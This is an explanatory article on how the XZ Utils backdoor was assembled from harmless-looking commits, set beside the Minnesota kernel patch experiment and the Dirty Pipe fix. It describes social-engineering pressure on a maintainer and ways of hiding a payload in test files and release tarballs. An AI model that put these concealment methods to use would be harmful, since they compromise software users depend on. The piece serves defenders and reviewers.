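# Backdoors Built from Harmless-Looking Commits: XZ Utils, the Linux "Hypocrite Commits" and Review of AI-Written Code

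## What a reviewer sees when a change is proposed

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and modify. Developers usually change it in small recorded steps called commits, each with an author, a date and a message. Someone outside the project proposes a change by submitting a patch, which a reviewer reads and then accepts or rejects. The reviewer works mainly from the author's written description and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Approving each proposed change on its own is called per-change review.

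A program's behaviour depends on all of its code together, so a reviewer who looks at one change at a time can miss that a few harmless-looking changes combine into something harmful, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden code that gives its author access the program's users never granted. One attacker and one pair of researchers have exploited this weakness in very widely used projects.

The attacker targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools with a library that many Linux systems rely on. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name "Jia Tan" contributed diligently for more than two years, then published a release containing a backdoor in February 2024. The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and warned the public on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two distributions, which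 package many projects into an operating system.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran their experiment on the Linux kernel, the core program of every Linux system. In August 2020 they mailed its developers three small fixes, each of which would also have created a serious memory error. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* reports that Wu and Lu stopped all three before anyone merged them. The experiment led to a public dispute in 2021.

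### From the patch to a user's machine

A small kernel repair from February 2022 is a good example of the ordinary, honest process because most of its records are public. Max Kellermann, who develops web-hosting software, traced corrupted log files to the kernel after months of investigation. He explains in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that two kernel functions created a "pipe buffer", a small record that helps one program pass data to another, without setting the record's "flags" field to a starting value. The field kept whatever was already in that piece of memory. The repair adds one line to each function to set the field to zero.

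Kellermann (2022) mailed the patch on 21 February to two public mailing lists and to Al Viro, the maintainer who would decide on it. (A maintainer can accept changes and publish releases.) The description is a single sentence: the two functions can create a new pipe buffer, but the line that sets the flags is missing. A "Fixes" line below it identifies the 2016 commit that introduced the two functions. For the first function, the diff shows the new line with three unchanged lines above it and three below, so the whole patch shows a reviewer about fourteen lines of code. A reviewer who doesn't already know what the flags control, or which other parts of the kernel read them, has to look elsewhere.

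The missing line let ordinary users overwrite files that they had permission only to read, but someone who saw only that sentence and those fourteen lines would probably have taken the patch for housekeeping. Kellermann had reported the vulnerability privately to the kernel's security team the day before. Viro, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, and another developer then suggested that Kellermann post the patch without the details of the vulnerability, presumably to keep attackers from learning of it before users had the fix. The description was true, but it left out the most important consequence, and readers of the public lists had little chance of noticing the omission from the mail alone.

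Viro (2022) replied a little over five hours later: "Applied, will push to Linus..." He was familiar with the private report, so his short answer is not evidence that he read the patch carelessly. But the archive shows that he accepted the patch, but not what he checked.

"Applied" meant that the patch was now in Viro's own copy of the kernel source. Only Torvalds can merge changes into the mainline, the kernel's main version, and he cannot reread them all. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, he directly chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches that went into version 2.6.38. The rest came in batches from the maintainers of subsystems such as networking or memory management, who in turn take batches from maintainers below them. He looks closely at some batches but generally trusts the people who send them. Kernel developers call this arrangement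 a "chain of trust".

On 23 February Greg Kroah-Hartman, who runs the stable releases (updates to kernel versions that people already use), published three of them containing the fix. The stable version of Kellermann's commit ends with "Signed-off-by" lines from Kellermann, Viro and Kroah-Hartman. Under the conventions in the Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches*, a developer who signs off declares only a right to submit the patch for inclusion, though a newcomer could easily read the three lines as independent approvals of the code. Developers use "Reviewed-by" to vouch for correctness and "Tested-by" to report a successful test, and this commit has neither tag.

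Most people get the kernel from a distribution, whose engineers either adopt a finished release or copy individual fixes into the older version they maintain. At the distribution openEuler, Zhihao Cheng copied over Kellermann's two-line fix, and Zhang Yi added a "Reviewed-by" tag to openEuler's copy of the patch. Debian's *CVE-2022-0847*, a public record kept by its security staff, lists the security advisory for the flaw and the package versions that contain the fix. A user who installs the update sees only a package name and a version number, and has to trust that the earlier steps were done properly.

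Distributions often build software from a release tarball, an archive of source files that a maintainer prepares. Its contents need not match the project's repository. The person who packages XZ Utils adds legitimate files that the repository lacks, so an extra file in the tarball is not suspicious in itself. Reviewers reading diffs of proposed changes never see the added files. A single person tagged and built each XZ Utils release, and Debian had version 5.6.0 in its "unstable" branch two days after publication.

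Approved code can also take weeks to reach users. Menzel (2026), in *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier*, traced a fix for the kernel vulnerability Copy Fail. The fix reached mainline on 5 April 2026, the newer stable series on 11 April, and several older series only on 30 April. Debian's stable version did not yet have it when the vulnerability became public. A maintainer's approval is therefore a poor guide to when users will get the code.

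### Contributors and maintainers

Kellermann acted as a contributor in this case. A contributor can propose any change, but someone with more authority has to accept it before it goes into the project. A maintainer usually has commit access, which is permission to add changes to the project directly. Unless the project requires a second reviewer, maintainers with this access can add their own work without anyone else's approval.

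The two cases differ in whether the attacker needed a reviewer's approval. Wu and Lu assumed an adversary who is not a maintainer and can only send in small patches that have to pass review. Jia Tan started in that position but by the end of 2022 could merge commits without asking. The Minnesota experiment is therefore evidence about how well review works, while the XZ backdoor is largely evidence about what a trusted person can do once review is no longer compulsory for them.

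Both projects take patches by public mailing list, but they differ in how many people read them. About 2,000 developers work on the kernel each year, and a typical release contains some 13,000 changes. Several people have the chance to object to a kernel patch before Torvalds merges it. Other developers comment on it on the relevant list, and a subsystem maintainer accepts it. It then appears in linux-next, a trial version that combines everything meant for the next release, where testers can try the changes together.

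People have the opportunity to review a patch posted to a public mailing list, but they may not take it. The main kernel list can reach 500 messages a day, and the kernel documentation advises newcomers not to try to follow every conversation, because nobody else does. Most maintainers have day jobs. Maintainers also write many of the small patches themselves. When Wu and Lu examined 500 recent minor kernel patches, they found that maintainers had written 47.8% of them.

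Lasse Collin was the only person who regularly reviewed changes to XZ Utils. He had designed its file format in the 2000s with help from others, and in June 2022 he was still running what he called "an unpaid hobby project" on the mailing list. A month earlier he had apologised for being slow and mentioned that many emails were waiting for his reply. Patches waited until he had time for them, and there was no subsystem maintainer above or below him who might catch what he missed. A second maintainer reduces the workload, but the newcomer's changes may then go in without anyone else reading them. Some small projects (Wu and Lu mention libjpeg and readelf) accept only bug reports from outsiders and write every fix themselves, which keeps out malicious contributors but doesn't protect against a malicious maintainer.

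### Why projects ask for small changes

Projects have good reasons to take changes in small pieces. In *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's developers ask that each patch contain a single logical change and be "justifiable on its own merits". One reason is readability. If a single patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some data structures and reformats the code, reviewers may well pass over it and lose the fix. Patches can also be too small. One developer split edits to a single file into 500 patches, which made him unpopular.

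Small steps also help with testing and repair. The kernel must build and run after every patch in a series, so developers can trace a fault by bisection. They test a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discard the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeat. Kellermann had 185,011 commits between a version without the corruption and one with it, and bisection narrowed them to one in 17 steps. Developers can then examine that commit and, if necessary, undo it without disturbing the rest.

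The preference is strictest in the rules for stable releases, which the Linux kernel documentation currently lists in *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*. A patch must already exist in the mainline in the same or an equivalent form, be "obviously correct and tested", and be no longer than 100 lines, including the unchanged context lines in the diff. It must either fix a real bug that bothers people or just add a new device's identifier. A theoretical problem does not qualify unless the author explains how somebody could exploit it. After the stable maintainers circulate a batch, a review committee has 48 hours to approve or reject each patch, although security fixes can come straight from the security team and skip that cycle.

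Older versions of the list, including the one that Wu and Lu reproduced, also required a patch to fix only one thing. Leemhuis (2023) removed this rule in a documentation patch. He argued that patch authors almost always have to deal with it earlier, when the change enters the mainline, and that the general guide for submitting patches already covers it. The requirement therefore still applies at that earlier stage. The Linux kernel documentation still had the shortened list in March 2026.

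These rules are sensible, and they keep many risky changes out of systems that people depend on. They also focus everyone's attention on the individual patch: its length, its stated purpose and whether it looks right.

### What the changes do together

Kellermann's bug came from two changes that did harm only in combination. The two functions entered the kernel in 2016 without the line that sets the flags, which was harmless because none of the flags that existed then did anything important. In 2020 another commit reorganised the pipe code and introduced a flag that decides whether new data may be added to an existing buffer, so the leftover values began to matter. Bisection led Kellermann to the 2020 commit, where the corruption began, while the "Fixes" line in his patch refers to the 2016 commit, where the omission was. Had somebody noticed the missing line in 2018, the repair would arguably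 have failed the test for stable releases, because the omission was causing no problems at that time.

Copy Fail seems to have a similar history. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, from the security company Antiy, attributes it to three changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each faultless when examined alone. That analysis is second-hand, and "faultless" may be generous to one or other of the changes, but the pattern is familiar. No one planned either combination. Reviewers approved honest work, years apart, and the flaw came from how the changes interacted.

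Kernel developers ask patch authors to say in the description if a change depends on another patch or prepares for a later one. They also discourage adding code that stays unused until the last patch of a series enables it, because bisection would then identify the last patch as the source of a bug that is elsewhere. Both conventions depend on the author wanting the reviewer to understand the plan, and an attacker can leave out the explanation.

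To work out what a series of changes does together, a reviewer who sees one change at a time has the lines of the diff, the author's account of them, and as much of the surrounding code as they remember or find time to read. They cannot read patches the author has not sent yet. They also have little evidence of the author's intentions except the earlier patches. Those that Jia Tan had sent by May 2022, when Collin wrote that Jia Tan might get a bigger role in the project, seem fine even in retrospect.

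## How the XZ attacker became a maintainer

Jia Tan's first patch reached the XZ Utils mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added .editorconfig, a file that stores settings for text editors and has no effect on the compression code. A second proposal the same day would have replaced the project's test framework with Jia Tan's own library. On 12 November Jia Tan also started reviewing other people's patches. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's commits, emails and GitHub records. They thought Jia Tan handled even fairly complicated reviews reasonably well, and only the test proposal seemed suspicious to them in hindsight among these early contributions.

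At this point Collin still added every accepted patch to the repository himself, so having a patch accepted gave Jia Tan no control over it. Outsiders can check who added each patch in Git, the system that stores the project's history, because it records both the author who wrote a change and the committer who added it. On 7 February 2022 Collin added the first commit with Jia Tan's email address in the author field. It made the library check for missing data before using it. Przymus and Durieux date the first accepted contribution to 22 February instead.

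In November 2021, the Jia Tan account also submitted a change that replaced a printing function in libarchive, another widely used library, with a less secure variant. The project merged it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this the first suspicious commit involving Jia Tan, but leaves open whether it was related to XZ.

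### The pressure emails

On 19 April 2022 Jia Tan sent another harmless patch. Three days later someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that it had not been merged and that patches "spend years on this mailing list". Kumar had never taken part in the list before, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in the security blog post *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches, so the complaint about long delays did not fit them well.

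A second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked on 19 May whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a related project that Collin also ran. Collin apologized in his reply the same day, said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately, and mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan for the first time.

Kumar then became harsher. On 7 June he wrote that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care. He also reminded the list that the project was unpaid. On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking the repository. A week later Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, then used it to argue that Collin should know his limits and pass on either the C version or the Java version. On 22 June Kumar asked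 Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?"

Collin replied on 29 June that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way. As far as the public records show, Collin had not yet transferred any technical permissions. But Jia Tan started to act like someone in charge, and by September they were telling the list what the next major version, 5.4.0, would contain and which open issues they were tracking for it.

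The emails may only have hurried a decision Collin was already leaning towards. He had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan almost three weeks before Kumar demanded a new maintainer, and his stated reasons were Jia Tan's help and his own lack of time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* takes the view that the emails wore him down until he gave in ("It worked"), and it may be right. His private correspondence with Jia Tan would settle the matter, but it isn't public, and Przymus and Durieux list the lack of such messages among the limits of their study.

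The charge of neglect was also rather unfair. Between February and December 2022, the project gained 65 commits whose messages thanked someone for their help. No earlier year had more than 49, and the median was 16. Jia Tan was responsible for some of this increase, which would have made the offer of help look even better to Collin.

*Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN, argues that overwork only partly explains how Jia Tan became a maintainer, because paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome help from people they have never met. That seems right, since Collin had seen months of useful patches and competent reviews from Jia Tan, and very few maintainers ask for more before sharing the work.

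### From commit access to releases

The handover took place in several small steps between October 2022 and March 2023. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, the site that would soon host its code, on 28 October. Membership alone gives no special access, but GitHub requires it before someone can become a maintainer. Przymus and Durieux, however, say that Jia Tan created the organisation, along with the XZ Utils repository, on 12 December. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The difference matters because the owner of a GitHub organisation controls who else can change its repositories.

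On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan, and he named Jia Tan as a maintainer in the project's README file. Anyone who reported a problem in Jia Tan's code to that address would also alert Jia Tan.

Then, on 30 December, Jia Tan added a batch of commits directly to the repository. Collin must have granted commit access by that date. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024) puts the first direct merge at 7 January 2023, and The Intercept (2024) calls the exact timeline unclear. Jia Tan could now change XZ Utils without anyone's approval. Collin could still read the changes afterwards in the public history, if he had the time and a reason to look.

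Jia Tan gained control of releases within weeks. Collin built version 5.4.1, his last release before the attack, on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan built 5.4.2 on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, perhaps because they count a different part of the work. The person who builds a release decides what goes into the release tarball and signs it cryptographically so that distributions can confirm where it came from. On his page about the incident, Collin, whose user name is Larhzu, states that Jia Tan signed the tarballs Jia Tan created, including the two with the backdoor. The signatures were genuine, so a distribution that checked them would have correctly confirmed that the files came from one of the project's two maintainers.

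After March 2023, Jia Tan could write and merge a change, then package, sign and announce the release alone. A year earlier, Collin had to accept every patch from Jia Tan and build the release that carried it to users. The project's rules had hardly changed, because Collin had worked alone in the same way for years, and they had always depended on the maintainer being honest.

Jia Tan added the files that hid the backdoor to the repository as commits, but the instructions that activated them were only in the tarball. Collin's page confirms that the files are harmless without those instructions. Commit access was therefore enough to plant the files, but activating them required control of the tarball. Przymus and Durieux go too far when they say that Jia Tan does not appear to have exploited write access to the repository in the attack, only the position as maintainer.

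### Bug reports, the website and the kernel

Two days after building that release, Jia Tan asked to replace Collin as the primary contact for faults found by OSS-Fuzz. This Google service tests important open-source projects by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Lins and colleagues report that Collin approved the request by hand and confirmed that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. The change meant that Jia Tan could be the first to learn of crashes caused by code he or she had written.

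That confirmation soon proved useful to Jia Tan, who in July 2023 asked OSS-Fuzz to stop testing XZ Utils with ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function when it starts. The backdoor later relied on ifunc. Jia Tan said the feature conflicted with one of the testing tools. An automatic check at Google labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact and had a history of contributions to the project's test setup, and the request was soon merged. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide for themselves which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. This policy is sensible when developers want to find their own bugs, but in this case an outside service reduced its testing of XZ Utils because of a status that Collin had granted Jia Tan for unrelated reasons.

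Jia Tan also took over much of what users saw of the project. The GitHub form for reporting problems listed Jia Tan's address. Jia Tan altered the published security policy, a change the LWN article interprets as an attempt to limit how widely people would disclose flaws they found. On 19 January 2024, five weeks before the first release with the backdoor, Jia Tan gained control of the XZ Utils web page by moving it to GitHub. Collin presumably changed the DNS records to point visitors there. Przymus and Durieux found that the request that prompted the move came from a user without a credible GitHub history, while most people active in the project at the time had accounts going back years.

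Jia Tan never gained full control of the project. Collin wrote on his page that only he could access the main tukaani.org website and the copies of the code on his own server, while Jia Tan could access only what GitHub hosted. This made recovery easier after the discovery. Collin moved the project back to its old addresses, removed the record that pointed to GitHub's web page and stopped the shared email address from forwarding to Jia Tan.

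Jia Tan also came close to being listed as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's own XZ code. On 20 March 2024 Collin sent the kernel developers a set of patches that would have added Jia Tan beside him. The patches reached linux-next, the kernel's trial version, but never entered the mainline. Nothing suggests that Collin meant any harm. The listing would not have let Jia Tan bypass the kernel's chain of reviewers, but it would have made their future patches to that code look like the work of someone responsible for it.

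### How many of the commits were genuine

Popular accounts often give a total for Jia Tan's commits, but the totals differ. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Tar Trap Caught* cited more than 700 "mostly legitimate" commits without explaining how they were counted. The much more careful analysis by Przymus and Durieux gives no total for Jia Tan. Its dataset contains 1,020 commits, but that is not a count of Jia Tan's own.

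Jia Tan's contributions are hard to count, partly because it is unclear which ones to attribute to them. A count can include the commits they wrote, the commits they added for others, or both. Collin credited Jia Tan's earliest accepted patches with a line of thanks in the commit message, so a search of the author field misses some of them. The name in that field also varies between "jiat75", "Jia Tan" and, once, "Jia Cheong Tan", with two email addresses. Przymus and Durieux add that Collin and Jia Tan may have prepared some changes together before one of them committed the result.

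Przymus and Durieux report that Collin had to examine almost three years of Jia Tan's contributions, and that eight commits, all from 2024, proved malicious. Collin writes on his page that purging the malicious files from the history would have meant dropping eight commits, and he decided against it. Neither source counts the reverted ifunc code as malicious. The developers removed it to make the project easier to maintain, and it remains unclear whether its original author meant harm.

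The rest of Jia Tan's work was mostly chores. Przymus and Durieux labelled the changed lines in the project's history by type and found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code. Jia Tan worked mainly on code in 2022, shifted to maintenance such as translations and the build system in 2023, and did more coding again in early 2024. Jia Tan also replaced the project's existing translation process with their own translations, which covered so many languages that Przymus and Durieux suspect they were translated automatically or copied from other projects. Such work takes little effort and attracts little scrutiny, but each piece counts as a contribution.

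Here, a "legitimate" change is one in which reviewers found nothing harmful, whatever Jia Tan's reason for making it. A correct bug fix from 2022 improved XZ Utils for its users and also brought Jia Tan closer to the release process. This makes the record hard to use as a warning. Przymus and Durieux mention rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent as possible signs, but concede that an enthusiastic and skilled volunteer would often look the same.

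### Who was behind the accounts

The dated emails from Kumar and Ens are public, but it is an inference that they were sockpuppets, meaning false identities run by one party. The best evidence comes from the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in collections of leaked data. An address used normally for years would probably have turned up somewhere. Kumar and Ens also both pushed for the outcome Jia Tan needed, and neither returned to the list once the change was under way.

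The accounts' disappearance is weak evidence that they were fake. Eight people joined the mailing list between February and December 2022, and six of them were active only in that period. Two of the eight applied pressure, so at least four of those six did not. Rude complaints about slow maintainers are also common in open source. Przymus and Durieux searched for direct links between the accounts and found none. Most people who have studied the case still think the accounts were fake, and the coincidences make that the better explanation, but nobody has shown who wrote the messages.

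"Hans Jansen", who sent the ifunc patches in June 2023, raises a similar question. Collin merged those patches and reworked the last one, which Jia Tan then merged. Jansen's only other known activity online was a March 2024 request that Debian adopt the backdoored version. That request makes a connection to Jia Tan much more plausible than the patches alone do.

Jia Tan's identity was still unknown in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). Several people may have used the name. Fortune (2024) described the operation as probably state-sponsored, which the LWN article calls a reasonable guess, though still speculation. The argument for state sponsorship is that someone spent more than two years on the project with no visible income from it and built a complex, well-hidden tool at the end. States can afford that, but so can some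 criminal groups, and nothing public links the work to a particular government.

Attempts to locate Jia Tan from technical traces have had little success. Every commit records a time and a time zone, and Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, suspected that a few commits with unusual time zones indicated trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) objected in the same email thread that Collin had committed many of the changes with those time zones, which are the winter and summer time of Finland, Collin's home country. Two days later Colomar acknowledged another mistake in his timestamp analysis, which he had found using a script by Bachmeyer (2024). Even a flawless analysis would prove little, because the time zone comes from the settings of the author's computer, which the author can change. According to Boehs's post, Jia Tan connected to the project's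 chat channel through a VPN, a service that hides the user's real network address.

Collin never needed to know who Jia Tan was, and most projects would not have asked. Debian, however, accepts a new package maintainer's signing key only after other Debian maintainers have met the newcomer in person and checked a physical proof of identity. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could ask for some proof of identity when they promote a contributor to maintainer. They also note that an attacker can steal an identity or pay somebody to lend one, and that a public link to a real name could endanger people who write privacy software under hostile governments.

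### The approach to JavaScript projects

On 15 April 2024, two weeks after the discovery, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation warned that XZ might not be the only target. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), written by the heads of the two foundations, described what had happened at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects that billions of websites use.

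A council at OpenJS received a series of similar emails sent under different names from overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. The emails urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities" but named none. The sender or senders also asked to become maintainers of the project, although they had done little for it. OpenJS gave no one access. Its team then noticed a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation, warned their leaders and informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The alert does not name the three projects or identify anyone, so there is no public evidence that the same party was behind these emails and the XZ attack.

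The overlapping addresses are a more concrete sign of coordination than any public evidence about Kumar and Ens. In other respects the approach to OpenJS was much cruder. Jia Tan supplied months of patches before others began to press for a new maintainer, while the people who wrote to OpenJS asked for the position first. They were easy to refuse, so the refusal is little evidence of how the foundation would have treated a helpful contributor with a year of good work.

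Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also listed warning signs, including persistent requests from strangers for maintainer status, endorsements from other unknown accounts, and a false sense of urgency. They advise maintainers to notice messages that make them feel inadequate, a description that closely fits the emails Collin received. Some of the list depends on hindsight. The alert treats the 2021 libarchive change as the first step of the XZ attack, made to see who would notice, but there is no public evidence of that motive.

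The alert recommends that, where possible, a second developer review every change before it is merged, even when the author is a maintainer. It acknowledges that its recommendations "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack". At XZ Utils in 2023, the only obvious second reviewer was Collin, who had brought in Jia Tan because he could not keep up with reviewing changes.

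## The parts of the XZ backdoor and how each one looked

The backdoor was added in pieces between June 2023 and March 2024, and most of them looked like routine maintenance. After the discovery, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and published his conclusions on Tukaani, the project's website. His notes are the best guide to how each piece looked to someone who knew the code, although he wrote them with hindsight.

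Liblzma, the library in XZ Utils, began using ifunc in 2023. Ifunc picks which version of a function to use when a program starts. Landlock is a Linux sandboxing feature that lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need, so an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage.

| Part and date | Stated purpose | Role in the backdoor | In the XZ repository? | Who approved it besides Jia Tan? |
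|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ifunc patches from "Hans Jansen", June 2023 | Choose the fastest checksum function at startup | Gave the hidden code a place to start running | Yes | Collin, who merged the first patches and reworked the last |
| Request to switch ifunc off in fuzzing builds, 7 July 2023 | Avoid a conflict with a testing tool | Would keep the backdoor out of those builds | No, but in OSS-Fuzz's public settings | OSS-Fuzz, after an automatic check of Jia Tan's status |
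| Ignore-list entry for a build file, 15 February 2024 | Stop Git from reporting a generated file | Made the file's absence from the repository look normal | Yes | Nobody at the time; Collin later judged it correct |
| Binary test files, 23 February 2024 | Test decompression | Held the hidden script and the compiled backdoor | Yes | Nobody |
| Altered build script, 24 February 2024 | None given; it resembled a standard helper file | Started the hidden script | No, only in the release tarball | Nobody |
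| Typo in the Landlock check, 28 February 2024 | Make the check more accurate | Unclear; it switched off a sandbox in some builds | Yes | Collin, listed as committer |
| Replacement test files, 9 March 2024 | Make the files reproducible with a "constant seed" | Repaired faults in the backdoor | Yes | Nobody |

### The function-selection feature

XZ files carry checksums, short numbers computed from the data and used to detect later damage. Some processors have special instructions for computing them quickly, so liblzma contains several versions of the same function and must choose one. Many programs keep the address of the chosen version in ordinary memory. Bachmeyer (2024) points out in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort* that an attacker who corrupts that memory can send the program to other code. With ifunc, a small function called a resolver supplies the address at startup,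 and the system can then lock the table of addresses before the program reads any input. Bachmeyer therefore counts ifunc as a security feature.

So Jansen's patches offered more speed and followed an accepted practice. Collin wrote three of the June 2023 commits himself and Jia Tan merged them, so an honest maintainer wrote part of the code that the backdoor later used. The feature also had ordinary bugs. Users of the Gentoo distribution saw crashes in version 5.6.0, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes them to a real ifunc bug, because the backdoor was not present on Gentoo.

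The attacker needed the resolver because it runs before the system locks the table, so hidden code that runs as part of the resolver can change the table first. The patches contained no such code, so a reviewer in June 2023 had nothing malicious to find. They created a place where somebody could attach the code eight months later.

Bachmeyer isn't sure the backdoor needed ifunc, since there may have been another way to run code that early. He suspects ifunc also served as a covert flag. The script that installed the backdoor stopped if ifunc was off, so Jia Tan's July 2023 request for OSS-Fuzz to turn ifunc off would also have kept the backdoor out of Google's fuzzing builds.

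The request was at most an extra precaution. Under the script's other conditions, a build contained the backdoor only if somebody was making a Debian or RPM package from the release tarball, which would be an unusual way to fuzz a library.

The stated reason was also believable. The testing tool was AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors while a program runs. Collin himself had to exempt some of the fast checksum code from it, because that code deliberately reads up to 15 bytes outside the data it was given and ignores them. This is harmless, but the tool reports it as an error. According to a ticket in the Google Issue Tracker, Jia Tan filed an issue in the same month with LLVM, a compiler project, about a warning for certain ifunc code. A developer who sincerely wanted ifunc to work might have done all of this.

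### Test files that nobody could read

A compression library has to handle valid, unusual and damaged files, so XZ Utils keeps a directory of samples for testing. Most of these are binary files, which contain raw data instead of text, so a diff normally shows only that a file has changed. To learn more, a reviewer has to open the file with special tools and know what to look for.

Before Jia Tan arrived, the project had already explained in its README why it kept test files like this. People had made many of them by hand in a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". The explanation was true, but it also gave reviewers a reason not to ask where a new test file came from.

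On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added five files in a commit titled "Tests: Add a few test files." Two of them held the backdoor, one with "bad" in its name, to indicate a damaged file, and the other with "good". Fernhout (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, listed every test file Jia Tan had uploaded with the title of its latest commit, and the titles are all equally dull.

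*The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that the attacker disguised the code because a compiled program file with no source would have looked suspicious in the repository, while compressed and scrambled data looked normal in a directory of compressed and damaged samples. Jia Tan documented the "bad" file as having three sections, with the middle one corrupt. This was accurate, but the "corruption" was a reversible exchange of byte values, and the middle section hid a script. Someone who checked the description by decompressing the file would have seen it fail as expected.

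Freund wrote in his public warning, which Delalande (2024) quoted in full in a reply, that no test in version 5.6.0 used either file. Collin notes that the test script automatically tries to decompress every sample in the directory, so the files would have received that basic check. Both accounts can be true if Freund meant tests written for these files in particular. A reviewer could have asked what the new samples were for without reading their contents. On 8 March Jia Tan added a test that used the "bad" file. Bachmeyer (2024), in *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor*, thinks the test was meant to cover the attacker's tracks.

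Jia Tan soon had to replace both files because the backdoor was faulty. On 4 March Valgrind, another tool that checks running programs for memory errors, began reporting errors in Red Hat's distributions that pointed to the backdoor's entry function. Jia Tan fixed two real ifunc bugs on 5 March and committed a supposed Valgrind fix on 8 March, which *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes as a misdirection. The actual fix came on 9 March in a commit that changed only the two test files.

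In the message, Jia Tan wrote that the original files came from random data on their own machine and that the new ones used "a constant seed". A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator. The same seed always gives the same output, so this sounds like good practice.

It also undercut the README's excuse. A file made by hand may have no source, but the source of a generated file is the program and its seed. Anyone with both could have regenerated the files and compared them. Collin seems to have drawn this lesson, since he left one harmless January 2024 commit in place in case somebody later adds "proper files along with a generator program".

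Jia Tan also used honest feedback to disguise a change to the backdoor. Collin dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. He recalls once mentioning a file's dictionary size, which sets how far back the compressor looks for repeated data. Jia Tan used the remark as "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code". To anyone who saw the exchange, the update would have looked like a prompt response to a maintainer's comment.

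The 5.6.1 release made later updates easier to hide because its script also looked for instructions in test files that didn't exist yet. The attacker could have delivered the next fix by adding a new test file instead of explaining why two old ones had changed. Fernhout compared the two versions and found no test file that contained such instructions. The attacker also made an ordinary mistake in a new line meant to stop the script on systems other than Linux, which did nothing because it lacked two spaces.

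### The gap between the repository and the tarball

The test files did nothing without the trigger, which Jia Tan added only when packaging versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

XZ Utils prepares its build script with GNU Autotools, a widely used set of programs that work out how to compile software on a particular computer. The person who makes a release runs these programs and puts their output in the release tarball, so users can build from it without installing Autotools. This output includes helper files from other projects.

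One such helper is build-to-host.m4, which translates file paths between different kinds of systems. It comes from Gnulib, a collection of code that many GNU projects share. In February 2023, gettext's developers made the build files of gettext, the toolkit XZ Utils uses for translated messages, depend on this helper. Bachmeyer considers that change innocent, but because of it, an up-to-date tarball in 2024 ought to contain the helper. He speculates that the attacker may have been waiting for such an opening.

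On 15 February 2024 Jia Tan added the helper's name to the project's ignore list, which tells Git which untracked files to ignore. Collin still considers this entry correct, because the standard tools create the helper along with several other files that don't belong in the repository. But the entry also gave the attacker an innocent explanation for why the tarball contained a file that the repository lacked.

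The version of the file that Jia Tan packaged on 24 February differed from Gnulib's. It had a higher version number, a more recent copyright year and a few dozen extra lines in the dense style of such files. Some of the added comments were false. One described the line below it as a search for settings from another build tool, but that line searched the source files for the "bad" test sample. *The xz attack shell script* describes the differences as "fairly plausible" to anyone who checked.

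That check would have meant comparing the packaged helper with Gnulib's original, which is never required in per-change review. A reviewer of the XZ repository saw only the file's name on the ignore list. The altered file was still public, because anyone could download the tarball and Debian kept a readable copy of its contents on its website. GitHub's release page also offered an archive made automatically from the repository, which did not contain the file. Of these two source packages for the same release, only the one Jia Tan made could install the backdoor.

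When Collin audited Jia Tan's earlier releases, he found nothing malicious. They differed from the repository in ordinary ways: updated translation files, a generated change log, and PDF manuals that were hard to reproduce because they contain a timestamp. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* lists Jia Tan as the builder of version 5.4.2 in March 2023, but Collin writes that he made and signed the tarball for that version himself and that Jia Tan signed only the repository's tag. The first tarballs he attributes to Jia Tan are those of 5.2.12 and 5.4.3.

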